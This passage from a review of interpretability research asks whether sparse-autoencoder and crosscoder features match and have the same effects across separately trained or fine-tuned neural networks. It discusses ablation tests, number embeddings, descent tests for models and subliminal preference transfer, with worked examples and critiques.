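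This is compatible with the proof in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The paper counts two representations as similar only if they preserve everything about the input, and it defines functional similarity by the information available for a task, not by how later layers use that information. The two three-unit networks have identical hidden layers, so any task that is possible from one is possible from the other. Their outputs are opposite because their later layers use the same hidden representation differently.

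### Removing a feature and its match

A more direct approach is to remove a feature, separately remove its match, and compare the results. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this with vision encoders, networks that turn an image into vectors, roughly one per small patch. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds on one layer of an encoder and used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE. Each had a match in each of the other four SAEs, which gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs.

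The test for each pair works as follows:

1. Subtract the first feature's contribution, its strength times its direction, from every patch's vector at the chosen layer. Run the later layers and record the change in the encoder's output, δ₁.
2. Start again from the original activations and do the same with the matched feature, whose strength comes from the second SAE. Call this change δ₂.
3. Calculate the output error, Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖², over 500 images that the SAEs were not trained on.
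4. Pass the pair if the error is at most 0.25.

In other words, the difference between the two changes can be at most half as large as the first change. A match with no effect has an error of 1, and one with an equally large but opposite effect has an error of 4. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an error of 0.25, so it just passes.

Li ran the test in three settings, using the encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP:

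| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs | Passed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,560 | 1,790 | 70% |

Li chose the limit of 0.25 before measuring these settings. A limit of 0.1 would lower the shares to 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and 0.5 would raise them to 16%, 46% and 75%.

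Chance can't explain the passes, because almost no pair passed in the controls:

- When the second SAE's decoder directions stayed random throughout training, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.
- When Li shuffled the matches among the sampled features, none of 1,536 pairs passed in any setting. Li added this control after seeing the main results.
- When the second SAE had learned from random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real activations, one of 2,560 pairs passed for DINOv2 layer 11 and none for SigLIP. Li did not run this control for DINOv2 layer 6.

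Another check shows that matching directions alone is not enough. Li copied each SAE, kept its decoder directions, and reassigned its encoder vectors to different features. Matched features then had identical directions but different patterns of activity, and none of the 640 pairs passed in any setting.

Pairs passed only if both their decoder and encoder cosines were above 0.7, the cut-off Paulo and Belrose used for shared features. Of the pairs above this cut-off, 59% passed for DINOv2 layer 6, 79% for SigLIP and 89% for DINOv2 layer 11. Counting features that meet the cut-off therefore overestimates how many have the same effect.

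Perhaps the second SAE sometimes divides one feature's job among several features. To test this, Li replaced the match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, fitted to reproduce the first feature's contribution. The number of passes rose only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Among the pairs below the 0.7 cut-off, at most 11 passed in any setting. A shared subspace is therefore less useful as a fallback than it seemed earlier. Even if two SAEs span the same subspace, the features of one may not be able to reproduce the effect of removing a feature from the other.

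The low share for DINOv2 layer 6 may be due more to the SAEs than to the encoder. On average, 552 of their features were active on each vector, compared with 76 for DINOv2 layer 11 and about 60 for the GPT-2 SAEs described earlier. They also had by far the fewest pairs above the cut-off. The SAEs for both DINOv2 layers learned from only 4,000 images, so larger training sets might give quite different percentages.

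### Predicting the result from one layer

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also compared what the two features add at the layer where they are removed. Suppose that on one patch they have strengths z₁ and z₂ and directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1. The squared difference between their contributions is z₁² + z₂² − 2z₁z₂c, where c is the cosine similarity of the directions. Adding this up over all patches and dividing by the sum of z₁² gives the layer error:

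1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here ρ is the cosine similarity between the two features' lists of strengths, and r is the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. Li's layer rule predicts that a pair will pass the output test if its layer error is at most 0.25. For example:

| r | c | ρ | Layer error | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.48 | Fail |
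| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20 | Pass |

Both pairs have the same similarity of direction, and only the agreement in activity separates them.

The formula also shows that a cosine of 0.7 is far too low to predict the same effect. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². For the error to be 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least √0.75, or about 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two features are always active together. This agrees with a second rule, based only on directions, that Li fitted to data from a separate setting. That rule requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71.

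The layer rule was wrong about 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings, while the rule based on directions was wrong about 57, 66 and 86. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it still outperformed the direction rule on a new sample of features from the same SAEs. The layer rule can still miss differences that arise in later layers. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a fresh set of images.

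The rule's success is less surprising given that both features belong to the same encoder. If two changes are nearly identical at one layer and then pass through the same later layers, they will usually have similar effects on the output. Two separately trained networks have different later layers and different coordinates, so the rule doesn't carry over to them. Li's results are therefore good evidence that retraining an SAE can recover features with the same effect, but they don't measure how often matched features in different networks have the same effect.

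### Effects that vary with the SAE and the context

Even in one language model, features that respond to the same word can differ in how much the model depends on them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which makes them easy to match. They deleted such features and measured the model's logit for the word, the score from which it calculates the word's probability. The logit fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and sparse autoencoder type.

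The amount of lasting damage depended on the SAE. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, which suggests that other features could take over. Features from two other families of SAEs were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues report this contrast for the same base model and suspect that it comes from how the SAEs were trained, because the choice of activation function could not explain it. Whether a model needs a feature thus depends partly on the SAE, and researchers who compare SAEs from different families could mistake a difference between the SAEs for a difference between models.

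A feature's effect can also change with the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. They rarely found a feature whose removal always changed the logits in the same direction.

One of their tasks shows why this is reasonable. The prompt repeats a sequence of random words, and the model has to produce the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with copying supports a different word in each prompt, so removing it lowers a different logit each time. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these usually still spanned several directions.

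A feature's average effect is therefore a poor guide to its job. The effects of two copying features could vary widely from prompt to prompt and still match perfectly on each one. Li's test accounts for this by comparing the two changes on the same images before adding up the errors.

### Number representations that only look alike

Separately trained networks can also share a pattern without sharing the ability that researchers would infer from it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the integers from 0 to 999. They put the models' embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the embeddings vary with each period. A spike at period 10, for example, means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers.

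Every language model tested had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and several models that aren't transformers. Older word embeddings such as GloVe had them too. A plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text also had them, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

Fu and colleagues tested whether all such models encode which numbers are even or end in the same digit. They used models of roughly 230 to 320 million parameters trained on the same text, and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They report the probe's accuracy as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. With ten possible remainders, guessing is right 10% of the time, so a kappa of 85 means an accuracy of 10% + 0.85 × 90% = 86.5%.

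| Source of the embeddings | Kappa, remainder after dividing by 2 | Kappa, remainder after dividing by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | About 0 | About 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Gated DeltaNet is a modern design that also works this way. The ordinary LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe could not recover remainders from the LSTM. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, largely fixed this for remainders after division by 2 and partly fixed it for division by 10.

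Fu and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a theorem showing that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for the probe to work. If we group the numbers by remainder, the strength of the spikes measures how far apart the groups' average embeddings are. Without a spike, the averages are identical, so the probe can't tell the groups apart. Even when a spike is present and the averages differ, the embeddings within each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap.

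To prove the second part, they use embeddings that consist of a single value, A × (remainder) + B × (number of complete cycles). For division by 2 with A = 1, the numbers 0 to 7 have these values:

| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Gap between averages | Best result with one cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1 | 8 of 8 correct |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 5 of 8 correct |

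The spike is the same size in both rows because the gap between the averages is the same. In the second row, though, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut separates them. With all the numbers from 0 to 999, a single cut in that row would classify at most 50.1% correctly.

The first part of the theorem is slightly too strong as stated. If three even numbers had the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers were all at 0, both groups would average 0, but a threshold at −0.5 would still classify five of the six correctly. This doesn't affect the experiments, because the probe is a logistic regression, whose best fit ignores the embeddings when the averages are equal.

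Changing the training text confirmed that the spikes depend only on how often each number occurs, while readable remainders also depend on the contexts numbers appear in. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, drawing each number at its normal rate, the spikes stayed but the probe read remainders no better than chance. When they swapped numbers between documents while keeping their order, the probe's kappa for remainders on division by 10 fell from 85 to 29.

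A successful probe still doesn't show that a model uses the information. Fu and colleagues found that their original transformer learned addition much faster than the one trained on random numbers, which suggests that the structure of its embeddings is useful. But training on random numbers would also have prevented the model from learning almost anything else about numbers, so the embeddings may not explain the whole difference.

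### One circle, two ways to add

Networks can even use the same structure in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks it calls Clock and Pizza both represent the numbers as points on a circle. The Clock networks add the two points' angles, which requires multiplying their coordinates.

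The Pizza networks average the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 1 and 3 points towards 2, and their sum is 4. The average of 7 and 9 points towards 8, and their sum is 16, which is also 4 o'clock. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other and give the same answer, the network only has to compute which line through the centre the average lies on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

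The circles in two such networks would match very closely, but an explanation of how one network adds could be wrong for the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a single network can use both methods, and proposes a more abstract algorithm shared by networks trained on this task. Whether two features do the same job may therefore depend on how abstractly we describe the job.

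### Features that help or harm medical reports

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) compared features across models by their effects instead of their activity. They studied RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write reports on chest X-rays. They trained separate SAEs on each model, removed one feature at a time, and had an automatic scorer count four kinds of error in the resulting reports: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity.

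They called a feature "boost" if removing it increased errors, because strengthening it should help, and "suppress" if removing it reduced errors. At each of four layers, they took the top 100 features of each kind and worked out what share of them mainly affected each type of error. To measure the overlap between two models, they added up the smaller of the two shares for each error type and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If the shares were 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% in one model and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the other, the overlap would be 90/110, or 0.82.

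| Models | Overlap of boost features (95% interval) | Overlap of suppress features (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 (0.60–0.75) | 0.42 (0.33–0.50) |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.56–0.94) | 0.58 (0.45–0.71) |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.65–0.80) | 0.41 (0.25–0.62) |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that models share features that improve reports but have their own ways of making mistakes. Based on the text that activates RadVLM's features, they suggest this is because boost features reflect general habits of good reporting, such as going through the lungs, heart and bones in turn, while suppress features respond to stock phrases, which may differ from model to model.

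The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't match individual features. Two models could have identical profiles with no corresponding features, much as two brain areas can have the same ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons but different cell types. The intervals for boost and suppress features also overlap for RadVLM and CheXOne, although the paper says they never do. Each interval comes from only four layers.

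Noise could also explain part of the difference. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues screened each feature on only 100 reports. In one RadVLM layer, removing the strongest boost feature for missed findings added 0.37 errors per report, while removing the strongest suppress feature prevented only 0.09. Suppress effects were also smaller for false findings. Smaller effects are harder to measure, and noisier profiles would tend to overlap less even if the models were equally similar in their boost and suppress features.

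Strengthening the boost features and removing the suppress features raised an overall quality score by 5% to 17%, so the selected features matter within each model. But each model used its own list of features, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did not test whether a boost feature from one model has a counterpart in another that improves reports in the same way.

### Which matches predict a shared effect

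Within one network, the most reliable sign that two features have the same effect is that they point in nearly the same direction and are active in the same places with similar strength. Li showed this for two vision encoders. The reasoning behind the layer error also applies to language models, although the percentages may not. Similar directions alone can mislead badly. A shared label can too, since Cho and colleagues found that features for the same word vary in importance from one SAE family to another.

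The evidence is much weaker between networks. When features have similar activity, it is reasonable to guess that they have the same effect. The steering vector that worked in both Llama and Qwen supports this guess, though it combined many features. A pattern such as the number spikes is even weaker evidence, because it can come directly from the statistics of the training text.

A version of Li's test could measure this directly for two language models with the same tokenizer. Researchers would remove a feature from one model and its match from the other, then compare how the models' next-token probabilities change on the same text. They would again need shuffled matches and retrained SAEs as baselines. If the probabilities changed differently, the result would still be hard to interpret, because only one model might have other features that compensate for the loss.

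## Is agreement between networks inherited or reached independently?

How much we can infer about one feature from its match in another network depends partly on why the two match. A network inherits features only if it is a fine-tuned copy of another. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so any features they share arose by convergence.

### Recurring features as convergent evolution

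Chris Olah compares recurring features to convergent evolution in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Dolphins and bats evolved echolocation separately, and Olah argues that training similarly keeps producing the same features and circuits (connected groups of features) in different models. Olah and collaborators call this "universality".

Olah calls the note rough and speculative, writes about evolution as a layperson, and might not stand by it after more thought. An important caveat for matching is that the best-known cases of convergence involve capabilities, such as flight, whereas features are internal. Two networks trained on the same task can be expected to acquire the same capability. Olah instead compares a recurring feature to two organisms independently coming to use the same chemical. A recurring circuit is more specific still, like the same mutation arising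 twice.

We therefore can't conclude that two systems share parts just because they share a capability. Bats and dolphins both echolocate, but bats make their calls with the larynx and dolphins make theirs in the nasal passages, so a detailed account of one would mislead someone studying the other.

Olah also describes a case with no clear biological parallel. Every vision network Olah had studied contained units that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture, but in some of the largest these seemed to be several specialised detectors rather than one general one. Although this resembles an ancestral species splitting into two, the larger network did not develop from the smaller one, so ancestry cannot settle which specialised detector is the "same" as the general one.

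### Homologous architectures

In the opinion article *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, Kist (2026) uses the biological terms differently. Kist calls two architectures homologous if they share a design heritage, like ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image classifiers built from the same kind of block but with different depths. Convolutional networks and vision transformers are convergent in Kist's terms because they perform similarly despite very different designs. Kist describes the analogies as "conceptual rather than literal".

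This usage applies homology to a network's architecture rather than to its trained parts. Architecture reveals little about what those parts do, as one of Kist's own examples shows. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output can compute AND, OR or XOR, depending on its weights. All three versions have the same architecture, so they are as homologous as architectures can be, yet their hidden units do different things. Researchers can use a shared architecture to decide which kinds of components to compare, such as attention heads with other attention heads, but not to determine which head in one network corresponds to which head in another.

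Kist also proposes building a family tree of architectures from their structural similarity, for example by aligning their sequences of layers as biologists align DNA. Similarity is evidence of descent but not proof, because engineers often invent the same thing independently. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 design traits that different research groups invented independently at least three times. Attention and gating each had five separate origins, or four under a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no shared authors. A tree based on similarity alone could wrongly show such traits as inherited.

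### What a fine-tuned copy inherits

Descent through fine-tuning leaves a clear trace in the weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test for this descent using the arbitrary order of units. For each MLP layer, they pair the units of two models so that the incoming weights are as similar as possible, then check whether paired units tend to have the same number. In unrelated models, unit 512 is no more likely to pair with unit 512 than with any other, so the rank correlation between the paired numbers should be near zero.

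They applied this to 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, which gave 210 pairs. The test correctly identified all 69 pairs with a shared origin. These are some of the comparisons with Llama 2:

| Model | Related to Llama 2 by descent? | Difference in predictions (log scale) | Probability of such well-ordered pairs by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
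| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 | About 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | About 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |

Llemma was developed from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and its units stayed in the same order as Llama 2's. But its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of Llama 1, which was trained separately. Similar behaviour is therefore a poor guide to ancestry in networks, as it is in animals.

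A network can also inherit weights from one with a different architecture. Zhu and colleagues found inherited weights in StripedHyena, a hybrid model with some layers taken from the transformer Mistral-7B. They also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B its makers had used to create the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. A part can therefore have an inherited counterpart even when its layer number has changed.

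Because inherited units keep their places, the copy also starts with the original's coordinates. Feature directions can therefore be meaningfully compared between the two, though such comparisons are misleading between unrelated networks. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used these comparisons to study six ways of training a model on preferences between answers. They trained crosscoders on three base models and their tuned copies, then compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors and the angle between them. They classified features as shared, amplified, weakened, redirected or specific to one model.

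Most features survived in every case. One method, DPO, redirected many of them, and another, ORPO, weakened many. After either method, a simple classifier was worse at telling preferred from rejected answers in the Llama and Qwen models. ORPO also cut Llama's score on a general benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weakened features in Llama may be signs of a damaged model. Sinha and colleagues did not remove or strengthen individual features, so they can't say whether a redirected feature still has its old effect.

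### Features before and after reinforcement learning

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested effects in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They made two copies of each of two Qwen models and trained both copies on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating full solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other learned by reinforcement, with rewards that depended on the final answer.

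Using crosscoders, Shi and colleagues found that most features were about equally strong in the base model and its copies. Supervised fine-tuning added many new features and suppressed many old ones, while reinforcement learning added and suppressed far fewer. They also compared the most distinctive features at five points in training and found that those from supervised fine-tuning settled earlier. This result is less certain because they trained a separate crosscoder for each point, so some of the change in features could come from differences between the crosscoders.

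The researchers then looked for features that could explain why reinforcement training on mathematics alone had also improved the copies at several unrelated tasks. For each task, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the copy got right, and looked for features that were more active in the copy. Fifty features met this criterion on all five tasks in the smaller model, and 16 did in the larger one.

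Setting those 50 features to zero made the smaller copy fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the task. Setting the same features to a high value in the base model made it answer 21% to 38% of the questions correctly. The base model apparently already had these features but did not use them enough. The effects were in the same direction on two other benchmarks that were not used to select the features.

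The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the base model had answered every question wrong and the copy had answered every one right. On multiple-choice questions, almost any disturbance would raise a score of zero and lower a perfect one. Changing randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

### A feature that outlives its job

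When one network descends from another, researchers can ask what happened to a particular feature after its function changed. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* with a vision transformer that learned five tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two classes of picture apart. They trained one crosscoder on the five successive versions of the network, so each feature had a single activity pattern and a separate decoder direction for each version.

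They measured a feature's contribution to a task as the average of its strength multiplied by the correct label. Suppose a feature has strengths 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four pictures labelled 1, 1, −1 and −1. Its contribution is (2 + 2)/4 = 1. If the next task has the same labels but the strengths are 2, 0, 2 and 0, the contribution is (2 − 2)/4 = 0. The feature is as active as before, but no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

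Masip and colleagues found roughly this. The most important features for each task stayed active throughout, but their contributions changed substantially. One important feature from the first task seemed to respond to the background of the picture. Some of the change comes from the new tasks, since different pictures have different labels, but the network also changed. The decoder directions of features that mattered for an old task grew shorter as the network learned new tasks.

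The researchers also tested whether the network had kept the old features but its output layer no longer read them correctly. They built a new output layer aligned with the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so the weakening of the features seems to have caused most of the loss of accuracy. They call these results preliminary, and the crosscoder might have found different features with another seed.

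The crosscoder is also limited because it combines the activations of all five versions to decide when a feature is active, so it assumes a shared feature instead of following one through time. A more direct method would save the network every few hundred steps and match each feature to its nearest counterpart in the next version. If the network changes little between saves, each match is easy, and the chain of matches can connect an early feature to a late one even when the two no longer respond to anything in common. Matching only the first and last versions by activity would miss that connection.

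### One representation or many

Separately trained networks are not linked by descent, so we can expect their features to match only if the pressures that produced a feature in one network also acted on the other. How often that happens depends on what the pressures are, which researchers disagree about.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that capable models converge mainly because they all model the same reality. Supporters have good reason to hope that something like this is true. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that whatever many different networks share should depend only on what they have in common, so a theory of it could be simpler than a description of any one network. If the shared structure comes from the data, studying networks is also a way of studying the processes that generated the data.

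Convergence also has some mathematical support. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) looks for a minimal model of the process that a learner is trying to predict, and describes its results as encouraging for convergence. But it argues for convergence only among learners with similar data, which is a weaker claim than convergence regardless of the data.

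In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) think that this condition explains most of the agreement between networks. An Umwelt is the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, and doesn't see red. A network has an Umwelt too, determined by its architecture, training data and objective. According to Bosch and colleagues, representations match to the extent that these constraints overlap, so we should expect some systems to share some representations.

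The two sides also explain mismatches differently. If there is one best representation, a feature that other capable models lack is probably an error or a sign of incomplete learning. This is called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families being alike. On the Umwelt view, the unusual feature may suit that network's task. A network for recognising dog breeds and one for detecting tumours need different features, and neither has a better model of the world.

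Bosch and colleagues argue that the existing evidence for universality comes from a narrow sample. People took the pictures, wrote the text, named the categories and chose the objectives, and most of the models are convolutional networks or transformers. Agreement among these models may show only that they share a human Umwelt.

The results on language models fit this reading. Features in Pythia and Mamba, which were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, matched much better than features in four models from different developers. The spikes in number representations also appear in counts of how often people write each number. But these results also fit the other view, since its supporters can say that small models have not converged yet.

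Bosch and colleagues' main evidence is that differences between species, between people, and between people and networks are systematic. For example, most standard image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. This is evidence against treating every difference as random error, but it is weaker evidence against eventual convergence, because a system that is still learning can also make systematic mistakes. They also allow that constraints may overlap "on a deeper structural level" even when systems look very different, which weakens their own hypothesis because it could then explain almost any match after the fact.

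A fair test would have to specify the constraints in advance. Bosch and colleagues propose training models with data, architectures and objectives much further from human ones, for example models of smell or echolocation, and seeing where agreement stops. Until someone does this, if several models trained on web text share a feature, it is reasonable to look for it in the next such model, but there is much less reason to expect it in a model trained on something else.

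### Identifying a part before recording it

The harder problem is recognising convergence without assuming it. Biologists can identify a cell by its RNA before they record its activity, but interpretability researchers usually have to identify a feature by its activity alone.

Biological markers aren't perfect either. *On the hodological criterion for homology* (2015) cites the embryologist Gavin de Beer's conclusion that homologous structures need not be controlled by the same genes. It also describes a long dispute over a forebrain region in birds and reptiles. The region's connections resemble those of the mammalian neocortex, but for years the genes active during development suggested a closer relation to the amygdala and neighbouring structures. The article argues that connections are the better guide for structures larger than a cell. Biologists notice when markers conflict because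 they have more than one.

Connections are an obvious candidate in artificial networks, where researchers can read every weight. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) treats each unit in a trained network as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, then looks for clusters. In the three-unit network described earlier, unit 1 is at (1, 0, 2). Its match in the second network, which had the same activations but the opposite output, is at (1, 0, −2). The two units looked identical when matched by activity, but their outgoing weights have opposite signs.

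Outgoing weights are the more useful half of this marker, because incoming weights largely determine when a unit is active, so matching by them is close to matching by activity. The two networks in the example have the same inputs and output, which gives their weights common labels. In a deep network, most weights connect to other hidden units, which someone would have to match first. Weights are easier to compare at the input and output of a language model, because two models with the same tokenizer share a vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues could therefore recognise units that promote years or other sets of words from their outgoing weights.

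Zhu and colleagues tried something close to a two-marker test. Each MLP unit in Llama-style models has two sets of incoming weights, the gate and the up-projection, and multiplies the two results after applying a nonlinearity to the gate result. They ran text through both models and matched the units twice, once by gate values and once by up-projection values. If a unit has a real counterpart, both matchings should pair it with that counterpart.

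For models related by descent, the two matchings agreed far more than expected by chance, even after the researchers had retrained individual MLP layers from scratch. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the matchings agreed no more than expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same design and data but different starting weights and data order. At four points in training, the probabilities of getting at least as much agreement by chance were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. One value as low as 0.03 among four is not very surprising.

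This result is discouraging for matching single units, though the test could miss a few true matches. If both matchings correctly paired 1% of the units in a layer of 10,000 and paired the rest at random, the rank correlation would be about 0.01, roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Combining 32 layers should make even that small a correlation detectable, but only if the counterparts are in the same layer, and Gurnee and colleagues had searched every layer for theirs. The result also does not show that SAE features would fail. A similar test for features could match them by activity and then check whether their effects on the vocabulary agree.

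Training history is the best available marker of a feature's identity within one line of descent, because a chain of saved versions lets researchers trace the feature even if what it responds to has changed. Between separately trained networks, training history can show that two features appeared at similar times, but this is weak evidence that they match, since many features probably appear at similar times.

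### Can training produce types by itself?

Another possibility is that some networks do have distinct kinds of unit, and researchers only need to look for them. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to track which way a head was pointing. The networks received only the speed and direction of each turn and had to add up the turns.

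Brains that track head direction have compass neurons, which signal the current direction, and shifter neurons, which move that signal when the head turns. Both classes emerged in the trained networks, although nobody had built them in, and their connections resembled those of the biological circuit. Groups resembling cell types can therefore arise from optimisation alone, without genes to specify them.

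The head-direction networks converged under unusually clear pressure. Their task needs a stored direction and a way of updating it, so a division into two kinds of unit makes sense. Predicting text, by contrast, involves a huge number of overlapping tasks, and the classes that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 are much less specific. The two classes in the head-direction networks are also defined by what their units do. The units' connections are a useful check on that definition, but they aren't a regulatory identity that a unit would keep if its function changed.

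Engineers could give units something more like an identity. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) leaves all the connections random and evolves a set of internal parameters for each unit, which determine how it responds to its input and its own past state. On several control tasks, these networks did as well as simple networks with evolved weights. One could read these parameters without running the network. But they would only work as markers of type if similar sets kept appearing in separate evolutionary runs.

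### Does a substitute have to be homologous?

One could argue that the origin of matched features is irrelevant as long as they are useful, and biology partly supports this. Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843, before Darwin published his theory, as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". Anatomists could compare bones without knowing why they corresponded. *On the hodological criterion for homology* still holds that common ancestry explains a homology but isn't needed to establish one. The swimming neurons of sea slugs show that even true homologues may have different functions.

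The reply is right for some purposes. A researcher who wants to label a feature once and reuse the label in other models only needs the feature to respond to the same things in each. SharedSAE's labels usually carried over between models that had no common ancestor.

Owen's definition also shows where the reply fails. Under that definition, an organ can be the same even when its function differs, but matching by activity can't recognize a feature whose function has changed. Suppose fine-tuning turns a feature for medical advice into one for legal advice. Someone matching by activity would conclude that the medical feature had disappeared and a legal one had appeared, or would pair the medical feature with some other feature that responds to medicine.

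Ancestry can also improve predictions about behaviour that nobody has compared. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, provide a direct test. They trained a "teacher" model to favour a particular animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" on those lists. Students can pick up the preference even though the numbers never mention animals. The researchers counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, whose numbers came from an unbiased teacher. These are the results for small Pythia models, all with the same design and training text:

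| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same trained model as a starting point | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The share of runs that scored above every control was higher than the roughly 4% that chance would rarely exceed, so some transfer happened even between models with no common ancestor. Transfer was far stronger between two copies of one trained model. Models that share only their random starting weights are an intermediate case, because their ancestor started corresponding units at the same point but had no learned features to pass on.

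Some of the signal that passes between models is just how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model remained.

In a second family of models, OLMo, shared starting weights made no clear difference. When teacher and student were trained on different text, 37% of runs exceeded every control, whether or not the two had started from the same weights. With the same text but different starting weights, 48% did. The figure was again much higher, 86%, for copies of one trained model. A finding about one model is thus a much better guide to closely related models than to unrelated ones, but sharing random starting weights may matter less than sharing training text.
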